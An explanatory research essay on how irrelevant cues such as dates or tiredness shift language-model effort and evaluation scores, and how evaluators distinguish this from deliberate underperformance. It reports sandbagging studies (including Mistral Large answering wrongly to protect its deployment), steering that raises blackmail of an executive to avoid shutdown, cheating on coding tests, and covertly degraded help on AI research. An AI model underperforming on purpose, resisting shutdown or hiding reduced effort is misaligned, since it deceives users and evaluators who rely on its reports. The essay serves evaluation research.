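Steering shows that a signal inside a model can change its work, but an ordinary sentence might barely activate that signal. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) compares the scale of the original results with those from Llama 3.1 8B. In the tests with numbers such as drug doses, the similarity between Claude's activations and the emotion vectors stayed between about −0.08 and 0.08. At 0.08, the part of the activation along the emotion vector is 8% as long as the whole activation. In the preference test, the researchers added a vector half as long as a typical activation, or about six times as long as that part.

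The signal must also apply to the assistant, not just the user. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. Their values at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with their values just before the reply. When a user complained about having to write "yet another boring report", the model's reply began, "I think boring reports are still worth doing well!" When another user planned to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep, the reply called the plan risky. The users' boredom and tiredness did not carry over into these replies, though each example is a single reply cut off after 20 tokens.

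Researchers could test the whole route from prompt to reply by first measuring how far "You are exhausted" moves the model's activations along the "tired" vector just before the reply. In some runs, they would leave out the sentence and steer the activations by the same amount. In others, they would keep the sentence but cancel the movement. If the sentence affects the reply mainly through this vector, steering alone should reproduce most of the effect, and canceling the movement should remove most of it.

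Even then, the vector might represent a situation rather than an emotion. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that "desperate" may track circumstances that people describe in emotional terms, such as having few options left. In the coding tests, steering toward "desperate" increased cheating even when the written reasoning stayed calm, while steering away from "calm" increased both cheating and outbursts in capital letters. In a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely and negative ones made them less likely. Peiris argues that these results don't all fit a simple story in which bad moods cause bad behavior. Similarly, a vector for "tired" might partly represent a long shift or a late hour, and steering with it could bring out the behavior typical of those situations.

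*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions in animals reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's emotion vectors change its output without reorganizing these processes. By this reasoning, a "tired" vector that shortened answers would only simulate fatigue.

### Tiredness among the 171 words

Vectors for tiredness exist. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, derived vectors from 171 emotion words and grouped them by similarity. One group of ten, labeled "Fatigue", includes "bored" as well as "tired", "sleepy", "weary", "sluggish" and "worn out". Sofroniew and colleagues mention fatigue only as one of several other human concepts that models presumably represent. Their published results on cheating are about desperation and calm. No known study has steered a model toward "tired" and measured how much work it did.

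The replication's steering results were weak even for the better-studied emotions. It used a test in which an AI email assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down:

| Steering in Gemma 4 31B | Blackmail rate in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Away from "calm" | 91% |
| Toward "desperate" | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Toward "calm" | 82% |

The order matches the results for Claude, and *Gemotions* presents the nine-point spread between the two extremes as proof of a causal effect. But the standard error of that difference is about 4.8 points, so the spread is less than two standard errors.

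A model can represent a state without that state having much influence on its choices, as with emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. Hong found that in nine of 12 scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the vector for that emotion was the most active. But steering toward "content" changed the model's ratings of activities by an average of only −4.6 points, and steering toward "hostile" changed them by +0.7. These effects were in the opposite direction to Claude's and dozens of times smaller. Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, which made the model rate unsafe activities lower when steered toward positive emotions.

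### How later training changes imitation

Developers start with a base model, which only predicts text, and then train it to act as an assistant. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found that much of the emotional structure is present before this training. In the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the main dimension along which emotion vectors differ correlated with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Some of this structure was present in the representations of single words, before the model had processed any context. This supports the idea that human text supplies the associations, but Hollowell did not test whether these associations affect the model's work.

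Three Anthropic researchers describe the second stage in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They note that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because good code is not always the most likely continuation. Later training makes the better code more likely.

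In the mixture formula, such training makes careless authors less likely from the start. If it cut their share from 4% to 0.1%, the same likelihood ratio of 3.4 would shorten the average answer by about 6 characters instead of 212. That could explain why a cue that affects a base model has no visible effect on an assistant built from it. Researchers could check this by giving both versions of an open model the same unfinished programs with and without a note that the programmer is exhausted. Imitation should be stronger in the base model, while permission should appear mainly in the assistant, because developers trained it to serve a user.

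Other parts of the persona account suggest that some imitation would remain. Claude sometimes writes about "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon, apparently with worse reasoning at the same time. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that emotional conversations can make a model drift from its usual Assistant character. But the Assistant is an AI, and stories and articles rarely describe computers as tired, so a model that keeps to that character should be unlikely to simulate fatigue.

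Later training can also change which moods the model represents. According to The Decoder, it made vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. The shift was toward quieter emotions, but there is no evidence that it made the model work less.

Some of the perturbation may come from training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that developers may use a fixed system prompt in the later stages of training, which would make the model sensitive to any change in it. Varying the date, the hour and other irrelevant details during training, while always rewarding complete work, should reduce both this sensitivity and imitation.

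Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains. They expect that much larger amounts of later training could teach behavior that no human author has shown. An assistant could then cut its work short because training had rewarded short answers, even if no text linked tiredness to carelessness.

What people write about AI may also affect what a model produces. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Since December 2023, many articles have said that ChatGPT gets lazy in winter, and some of them have probably entered the training data of newer models. A model could learn from these articles to put in less effort in winter,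 even if they were wrong about ChatGPT.

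## How far can such cues distort a capability evaluation?

Irrelevant cues such as the date usually move a model's score by two or three percentage points on a test of about a hundred questions. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models, or to move a score across a nearby safety threshold. The effort setting, the token budget and the number of attempts often affect scores much more. Agents that stop early can score far below what they would reach if told to continue.

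### Best work and a single run

A test for dangerous capabilities must estimate what a skilled and determined user could get out of a model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests models at the upper limit of their abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research indicating that better elicitation, meaning better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, can improve results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. METR (2024), a group that evaluates AI models, gives further reasons for testing at this limit in its elicitation guidelines: users may find better prompts and tools after release, someone may steal the model and retrain it, and a developer may have adjusted the model to fail the test.

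A single run tests the model in only one context, and an unfavorable context could lower its score, change its rank or lead to a wrong decision about safeguards.

The earlier results suggest that the date is unlikely to lower the score much. Zahran and colleagues also compared the highest and lowest scores across 14 or 15 dates between 2024 and 2026, including the dates that changed each model's output most. The median gap was 6.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of about that size, because the best and worst of 15 random scores differ by about 3.5 standard deviations, or 6.4 points with 6.6% churn and 96 questions.

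One gap was too large to be explained by luck. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 49.0% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, with one date and 72.9% with another. Even with the study's highest churn, 23.7%, luck would produce a gap of only about 12 points. The model failed to finish its answer more often with the worst date.

Rankings are easier to change, because neighboring models often have nearly equal scores. In the year-long test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Qwen3-Next 80B ranked first on MMLU with the date June 26, 2024, and gpt-oss-120b ranked second. With the date June 27, the two swapped places, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from fifth to third.

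A limit on the agents' work can have the same effect. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tested four agents on summarizing clinical evidence, with a limit of 40 messages. Three of them often searched until they hit the limit, and 43 of 160 runs ended without an answer. The submitted answers were similar in quality, with average scores from 0.56 to 0.64. After repeating some of the runs with a limit of 80, the researchers concluded that the agents' ranking depended on the limit and declined to present it as a property of the models.

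### A score near a safety threshold

Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model answers 48 of 96 questions correctly, and the model answers 46, about two percentage points below the limit. With 6.6% churn, as before, the change in score between two dates has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The model therefore has roughly a one in four chance of reaching the limit on another date, even though the model itself has not changed. With 1,319 questions, as in GSM8K, the standard deviation would be 0.7 points, and the chance of closing the same two-point gap would be well below 1%.

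An evaluator who fears missing a capability might run the test with nine dates and report the best score. That causes the opposite error. The score on any one date has a standard deviation of 2.6 / √2, or about 1.85 points, and the best of nine random draws is expected to lie 1.49 standard deviations above the average:

1.49 × 1.85 ≈ 2.8 percentage points

A model that averages 46 correct answers would thus typically reach 48 on its best date, even if that date has no real advantage.

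As with the emotional sentences, evaluators can address this by confirming the best context on fresh questions. METR recommends that evaluators do this for all elicitation, improving the prompts and tools on a development set and then running the final test on separate tasks. A much higher score on the development set than on the final tasks is a warning sign. In the example, the fresh set would need about 340 questions for a real advantage of 2.8 points to reach two standard errors.

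Safety tests that keep only successful attacks have the same problem. Zahran and colleagues reran 786 prompts that had made Llama 3.2 3B comply with harmful requests when paired with one date. All 786 worked again with that date, but only 68% to 85% worked with each of eight other plausible dates. More than half failed with at least one of the eight, but only 2.5% failed with all of them. A tester who tried each attack with one new date would miss many that still work with other dates. The researchers also tested harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, without selecting them by past results, and no plausible date significantly changed how often a model refused them.

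### Cues compared with budgets and attempts

The largest comparison of test conditions is AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit many answers per task. The table compares some of its averages with the effects of dates, effort settings and tools described earlier.

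| Change in the test | Change in score |
|---|---|
| A different plausible date (median size, up or down) | 2.3 pp |
| Low to high effort, gpt-oss-120b on MMLU | +4 pp |
| Low to high effort, gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 | +42 pp |
| Tools added at high effort, gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 | +5 pp |
| 16 million to 30 million tokens, SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | +0.3 pp |
| 64,000 to 5 million tokens, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +11.9 pp |
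| Many submissions instead of one, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +6.4 pp |
| Many submissions instead of one, Humanity's Last Exam | +17.3 pp |

Larger budgets and extra submissions mostly raise scores, unlike changes of date. But a user who cannot check the answers would gain less from extra submissions than these results show, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it.

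The token budget can also change how fast models appear to improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the difficulty of security tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rises from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is working out how to find the point where more compute no longer lets them complete harder tasks. METR (2026) gives a similar rule, that a single score is enough if extra spending would not change it.

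### When more effort does not help

High effort can produce worse results than medium effort, as with gpt-oss-20b on the airline test, or add nothing. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions about whether to accept a sample, reject it or keep working on it. They measured regret, the average amount by which the model's decision was worse than the best one. Accepting a good sample was worth about 1, accepting a bad one about −1 and rejecting about 0.

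Regret was 0.268 with reasoning turned off and 0.057 with reasoning at low effort. Medium and high effort brought no detectable further gain, although a change of about 0.02 remains possible. Much of the improvement came from avoiding an error that had little to do with judging samples. Without reasoning, the model often asked to continue when the prompt implied that no time was left.

A time limit can make extra reasoning harmful. In another experiment, the model could only accept or reject, and any answer that took longer than 2.1 seconds counted as a rejection. More than half of the answers with reasoning arrived late, and the late ones were worth about five times as much as those on time. Under this limit, reasoning delivered less than half the value of answering directly. A repeat with 300 new decisions did not reproduce the advantage of answering directly, but late answers were again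 worth more than those on time. Testers measuring capability should therefore try several effort settings and remove any deadline that real users would not face.

### Getting the right answer every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested how reliably models do easy tasks. They wrote 544 prompts that most people can solve, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each prompt and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

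The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they passed the stricter test on only 86% of families on average. If errors occurred at random 3% of the time, they would pass on about 61% (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries. The rest came from prompts with mixed results, where a small cue could most easily change the answer.

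The top 12 models rarely lacked a capability altogether, since in most prompt families where they failed, they had trouble with just one of the four prompts. But Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the failure rates are not typical of easy questions. They also used no system prompt and did not vary the date or other irrelevant cues.

Kelly and colleagues state the effort setting beside every score, which is necessary because their results show that the setting can change how models rank. On the stricter test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4% at its xhigh setting but loses at least 18 points at low effort. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scores 83.4% and loses only 2.5 points at low effort, so it would rank above the newer model if both ran at that setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rises from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at max, while Gemini 4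 Neon's score hardly changes.

Higher effort mainly made the models more consistent. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 tries stayed near 100% at both low and high effort. That chance is the relevant measure of whether a model could ever help with a dangerous task, provided the user can recognize a correct answer. The stricter score is needed when deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised.

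### Agents that stop early

METR's guidelines list "laziness" among the failures that evaluators should correct. Examples include doing part of a task and suggesting that someone else finish it, giving up with plenty of budget left, and submitting an answer without checking it. METR calls these failures spurious because they are weak evidence about capability and a small amount of training or better software can fix them. The evaluator should fix the problem and repeat the run, continue it from the point of failure, or count it as a success. Failures with no obvious fix, such as a wrong idea about a difficult concept, still count as failures.

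METR also says that an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct a spurious failure of this kind, and that the failure recurs mostly in the same direction. If a cue made a model skip its checks, that failure would meet both conditions. The churn caused by dates would not, because it helps about as often as it hurts. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not tested them in a full evaluation when it published them.

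Repeating only failed runs creates another selection effect. A model that succeeds at random half the time would score 75% if every failure got a second try. Continuing the same run with a reminder to finish avoids some of this effect, because the model doesn't get a fresh start.

Early stopping is common. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 transcripts of agents built on nine models as they worked on 71 security tasks. On difficult tasks, several agents said in about 30% of their messages that the task could not be solved with the information provided. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and two used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one in every turn. The average pass rate counts all of these as ordinary failures.

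*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) measured how much stopping early lowers scores. Two open models attempted 41 hard security tasks, with up to 2,000 turns for each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stopped on its own in 96.7% of runs and MiMo-V2.6-Pro in 92.7%. In separate runs, the software summarized the context when it filled up and prompted the models to continue whenever they stopped. The average score, out of 16, rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. The gains shrank as the runs went on, with DeepSeek gaining 1.57 points between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

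The summaries may also have acted as discouraging cues. Some included a judgment that a goal was impossible, and DeepSeek then worked for an average of 66 turns before stopping again, compared with 116 after other summaries. On the same task and goal, DeepSeek succeeded in 10.6% of runs with such a judgment and 21.8% without one. A run that was already going badly could lead to both a pessimistic summary and a failure, so these figures don't prove that the wording did harm.

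Kang and colleagues then told the models to write that they had not yet found a way to reach a goal, instead of calling it impossible. They also had the software summarize sooner after repeated stops. With three runs per task, MiMo's score rose from 53% to 67% of the possible points, though the new wording may explain only part of the increase.

In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), some agents did much better when they could continue past 5 million tokens. A higher limit cannot help an agent that stops before reaching it, though, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked its task as complete early in the run.

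### Tools that leave the date to the clock

Most testing software makes the effect of the date hard to notice. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards, including lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. None of them fixes the date by default or records it with the results, and only four can save the full prompt the model received. The researchers also checked 16 published papers that used models whose prompts include the current date. Thirteen named the type of processor and ten described how the model picked its tokens, but none gave the date.

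Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the prompt where possible and leaving the rest unchanged. If the date can't be removed, they recommend keeping it constant and reporting it. Zahran and colleagues recommend keeping the date constant, saving it and reporting it, along with the random seed and similar settings.

Using a fixed date makes a result repeatable, but the score still includes that date's effect. No date is better for models in general, so testers can't remove the effect by agreeing on one. Averaging over several dates reduces it. In the 96-question example, averaging over nine dates cuts the standard deviation from 1.85 points to 1.85 / √9, or about 0.6.

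### A protocol for testing

The following steps would keep cue effects visible at little extra cost.

1. Save the exact text that the model receives, including the date, with every result, and use the same list of dates for every model. If the provider adds hidden text, record when each run took place and spread the runs over several days.
2. State the model version, effort setting, tools, token budget and number of attempts. Raise the budget until the score stops rising, or report the score as a lower bound.
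3. Instead of running the test ten times in one context, run it once in each of ten contexts that differ in irrelevant details, such as the date, the hour, the city or a neutral sentence. The number of runs stays the same.
4. Report the average and the standard deviation across contexts. With 500 questions and 6.6% churn, luck alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.066 / 1,000), or about 0.8 points. If the spread is much larger, some contexts probably have a real effect, which the tester should confirm on new questions. If a safety threshold lies within the spread, the test needs more questions before anyone relies on the result.
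5. Read the failed runs and a sample of the successful ones, looking for missing parts, skipped checks and early stops. Tell agents that stopped early to continue, and report the scores before and after. AI tools can help with the reading. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already uses them to find cheating, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, but a person should check a sample of what they flag and what they pass.

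## Can evaluators tell a response to a cue from deliberate underperformance?

Evaluators cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model responded to a cue or held back on purpose. They can often tell by changing the cue and the stakes of the test independently. Researchers have also developed ways to detect deliberate underperformance and recover the hidden ability, but they do not seem to have published any tests of these methods on a model that was only responding to a remark about tiredness, so nobody knows how many false alarms such cues would cause.

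### What makes underperformance strategic

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) defined sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation, which became the word's usual meaning in AI safety. The paper showed that prompts or training could make a model fail chosen tests while keeping its general ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) explains that "strategic" means the developer or the model itself brings about the drop, so an accidental drop doesn't count.

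Deliberate underperformance serves a goal, such as avoiding limits on the model's release, and depends on what the model believes about the test. A model that expected no bad consequences from a high score would have no reason to hold back. By contrast, a model can respond to a cue without any goal or any belief about being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a likely example, in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, although the models had nothing obvious to gain.

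Much of the early evidence for sandbagging came from models that were told to underperform. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the system prompt in the 2024 study told the model to give a wrong answer if the right one might provide dangerous information. A model that complies shows that it can underperform selectively, but the goal came from whoever wrote the prompt.

Sandbagging can also occur outside capability tests. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers models that hold back on safety work, such as a security review. Such sandbagging is harder to tell from laziness because there is usually no answer key, and a reviewer may not notice what is missing.

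### Changing the cue and the stakes separately

Suppose a model does badly on a test whose prompt says that it is exhausted and also that a high score would lead to restrictions. The possible causes predict different results when evaluators change the test:

| Test | Response to the cue | Sandbagging | Missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tiredness, keep the stakes | Better | No change | No change |
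| Keep the tiredness, remove the stakes | No change | Better | No change |
| Say that a low score would lead to restrictions | No change | Better | No change |
| Examine the failures | Skipped steps, unfinished answers | Wrong answers where the stakes apply, sometimes below chance | Errors mostly on hard questions |
| Train on a few correct answers | Better | Usually better | Little change at first |

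Evaluators should run the same questions with a tiredness cue, with stakes, with both and with neither. If a model scores 70% with neither, 67% with tiredness alone, 58% with stakes alone and 55% with both, then tiredness lowers the score by 3 points and stakes lower it by 12. If the score with both were 45%, the combined drop would be 10 points larger than the sum of the separate drops. The model might hold back more readily when there is an innocent explanation for poor work, but two distractions could also combine in this way.

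At scores near 60%, an experiment needs about 750 independent answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of tiredness. Detecting a 5-point interaction of this kind takes about 3,000 per version, because the standard error is twice as large.

In a version of the test with reversed stakes, Tice and colleagues asked Mistral Large, an open model, to do its best on 30 school math problems, but also gave it a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It got 66.6% right, and one of its wrong answers included the reasoning that a correct answer might jeopardize its deployment. In the control condition, the note said that the model would not be deployed if it did badly, and the published ratios suggest a score of 90% to 93%. The gap is only seven or eight problems, or about two and a half standard errors. But the two notes are so similar that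 added text alone is an unlikely explanation, which makes this a better control than most experiments on cues have had.

*Propensities Please* (2026) also varies the stakes. It compares a plain data-analysis question with the same question after a note saying that the model has answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer would lead to the removal of some of its capabilities. But the system prompt tells the model to underperform covertly on such tests, so a drop could mean that it followed the instruction. The plain version also has no note of similar length, so the added text itself could cause a drop.

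Even without the note, a model might recognize a familiar benchmark and treat it as a test with consequences. If its score stays low, the model could therefore still be sandbagging.

### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists use multiple-choice tests to catch people who fake memory problems. Someone who knows nothing should score about as well as a guesser, and scoring far below that requires knowing which answers to avoid. On 100 questions with four options, a guesser gets 14 or fewer right only about once in 200 tests.

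Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small models with ten-option questions in four subjects. The table gives averages over the subjects.

| System prompt (accuracy, %; guessing gives 10%) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 45 | 42 |
| High-stakes test, answers closely checked | 40 | 46 | 41 |
| Answer as a struggling student | 39 | 44 | 44 |
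| Deliberately underperform | 26 | 43 | 39 |
| Pick the least likely answer | 21 | 6 | 5 |

When told to "deliberately underperform", no model fell below chance in any subject. The instruction had little effect on Qwen and Phi, although the last row shows that they could avoid correct answers. Llama chose E or F for 58% of its answers, regardless of which option was correct. The high-stakes warning changed no average by more than a point. This is a useful check on whether alarming language affects scores, but the warning gave the models no reason to score low.

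Stronger models' scores can fall much further. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked Claude Opus 5 to answer four-option questions at a given percentage of its normal ability. It scored 98% when asked for 80% or 60%, 22% when asked for 40%, and 1.2% when asked for 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score also fell to 1.2%.

No kind of guessing produces such a score. If a model's choice of letter does not depend on the correct answer, its expected score is

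expected score = Σ_c p_c × q_c

Here p_c is the share of questions whose correct answer is the letter c, and q_c is the share of the model's answers that are c. The result is a weighted average of the p values, so it can't be lower than the smallest one. If the least common correct letter is the answer to 23% of the questions, a model that ignores the questions' content scores at least 23% on average.

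A score of 1.2% therefore shows that the model used its knowledge of the right answers. The score alone doesn't show why, but here the researchers had asked for a low one. Simulated fatigue would explain it poorly, because careless people don't systematically avoid the right answer. But a score above chance doesn't rule out sandbagging. When Gan and colleagues told a leading model to answer as a beginner, it scored 32% with errors spread over the options, and the below-chance test can't show whether a drop like that is sandbagging.

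### Missing work and patterns of errors

Skipped steps and unfinished answers suggest low effort, but they don't rule out deliberate underperformance. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes models trained to find security flaws in code and leave the hard-to-find ones out of their reports. A hurried reviewer could write the same report. Evaluators would have to check whether the omissions change with the stakes or with the cue, for example by giving the model the same code with a different stated purpose for the review.

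Which questions a model misses can also help evaluators tell real weakness from deliberate underperformance. Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score about as low as a smaller model from the same family. The larger model solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, compared with 15% for the smaller one, but missed more of the easy ones.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used this idea to build a detector that flags models that fail easy items but pass hard ones. They set its threshold to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models. It then caught at least 80% of the cases in which a system prompt had told a model to change its behavior on selected items. The items tested whether models refuse harmful requests, and the instruction was to be more cautious, so the rates may differ for capability tests. A cue that made a model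 careless could also trigger the detector, since carelessness causes failures on easy items too.

### Recovering hidden ability

To test methods for recovering hidden ability, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. For programming and mathematics, further training on a single correct example often recovered most of it. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because its answers are single letters, which give a model less to learn from than full solutions.

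Such a quick recovery suggests that the ability was already there, because a model can rarely learn a new skill from one example. But training on complete, correct answers should also undo a response to a cue, so recovery doesn't show whether the underperformance was deliberate. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a password is a simpler trigger than whatever might hide an ability in practice.

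Tice and colleagues recovered ability that models were holding back by adding random noise to their weights. Noise usually makes a model worse, but in a model that is deliberately underperforming, it may disrupt the holding back before it damages the ability. They tried increasing amounts of noise and divided each model's best score by its score without noise. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models told to underperform. A simple classifier based on the ratio was 96% accurate on models left out of its training.

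Some of these gains may come from noise stopping the models from obeying the instruction to underperform. Phi-3-medium, whose ratio was 10.3, must have started below 10% on questions where guessing gives about 25%, so noise that merely made it guess would have more than doubled its score. The rest of the tenfold gain requires real ability. Tice and colleagues did not test models responding to an innocent cue, but noise could raise their scores too if it weakens the influence of every sentence in the prompt.

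### An audit with innocent models

AISI and its partners tested detection under more realistic conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two that hid some ability and three that were benign. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' activations. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

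In the first phase, the team put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for every benign model. One of them overused double negatives, and another sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third was a small Llama model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected more from it than it could do and found its ordinary failures suspicious. An AI tool that read the transcripts flagged one benign model's score of 49.9% as a possible sign of careful calibration. The team raised no false alarms in an easier practice round. Taylor and colleagues attribute this partly to the benign models in that round not having such odd habits.

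Changing the prompt also misled the team, because seemingly random text raised some benign models' scores at least as much as it raised the sandbaggers'. The experiments with dates would lead one to expect small, arbitrary effects like these.

Training worked best. Training on one correct example restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, although the team ran out of time to try it on the relevant test for one of them. But a benign model also gained 10 points on GPQA after training, so a gain doesn't prove sandbagging. The noise method was much weaker than in the earlier study, with an average ratio of 1.09 on tests where a model was hiding ability and 1.04 where it was not.

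These benign models and the student and beginner prompts are the closest that any of the detection studies came to including innocent low effort as a control. But the rules kept low effort out, because a benign model could not score more than five points below the model it came from. A future audit could include a model that skips checks whenever the prompt mentions a late hour, whatever the stakes. The share of auditors who accused it of deliberate underperformance would be a direct estimate of how often cues cause false alarms.

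Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train away any underperformance without waiting to establish its cause. That makes sense for a capability test, where the score matters most, but the cause still matters to anyone deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised.

### Internal signals and written reasoning

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In the audit, probes for deception flagged one sandbagger on many tests but also gave false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes behave differently from model to model and transfer poorly between types of deception.

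Probes can also detect ordinary mistakes from a model's internal state. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe of a small Qwen model ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 79% of the time, even though the model had no reason to fail. A signal that an answer is wrong is therefore weak evidence that the model underperformed deliberately, and a careless answer in response to a cue might produce the same signal.

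A model's written reasoning can be much clearer evidence, as with Mistral Large. But in *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote that they intended to underperform on programming tasks and then produced correct code. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that written reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide, because leading models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

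### How many alarms would be true

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 1% of models sandbag, that a detector catches 80% of them, and that cue effects trigger it in 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, it catches 8 of the 10 sandbaggers and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990:

share of true alarms = 8 / (8 + 49.5) ≈ 14%

With the 10% false-alarm rate that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose, about 7% of alarms would be correct. If 10% of models sandbagged, 64% of alarms would be correct at the original 5% rate. Nobody knows what proportion of models really sandbag, so evaluators should run further tests after an alarm before anyone accuses a model or its developer.

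Cue effects could make detection much harder by adding false alarms and giving developers an innocent excuse when their models score suspiciously low. But evaluators might be able to measure these effects and subtract them. Suppose they rerun every flagged model without the cue, and this clears four-fifths of the false alarms but none of the models that are sandbagging. About 10 false alarms would remain alongside the 8 true ones, raising the share of true alarms to 45%.

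Evaluators can probably tell a response to a cue such as the date from deliberate underperformance. The audit counted a model as sandbagging only if its trigger raised the score by at least 10 points. On a test of about 100 questions, changing the date usually moves the score by only two or three points, so it would almost never cause a drop that large. Subtracting the cue's effect is less reliable in long agent sessions, where evaluators may not know which of thousands of lines is the cue. It also fails if the cue's effect depends on the stakes.

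### The dispute over Claude and AI research

Poor work can also come from limits that a developer sets on purpose. In November 2026, Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage", as Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied, "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". But Arbus added that Anthropic had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, which left it roughly as capable as Opus 5.5 in those areas. One example was kernel work, writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips.

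A user who knows how well Fable 5.2 does other work could easily mistake such a gap for a lack of effort. If the explanation is right, changing the date or the stakes would not close the gap. Training on a few correct examples might close it if the earlier training only suppressed the skill without removing it. Taylor and colleagues warn that failed attempts to remove a capability can leave a model that still has the capability but underperforms. Outsiders can't retrain Claude freely, but they can check the explanation by comparing Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on kernel tasks at several effort settings.

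Users had reason to suspect deliberate underperformance. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June, Anthropic said that new measures would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing leading AI models (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). The model would give weaker help without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After an outcry, the company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

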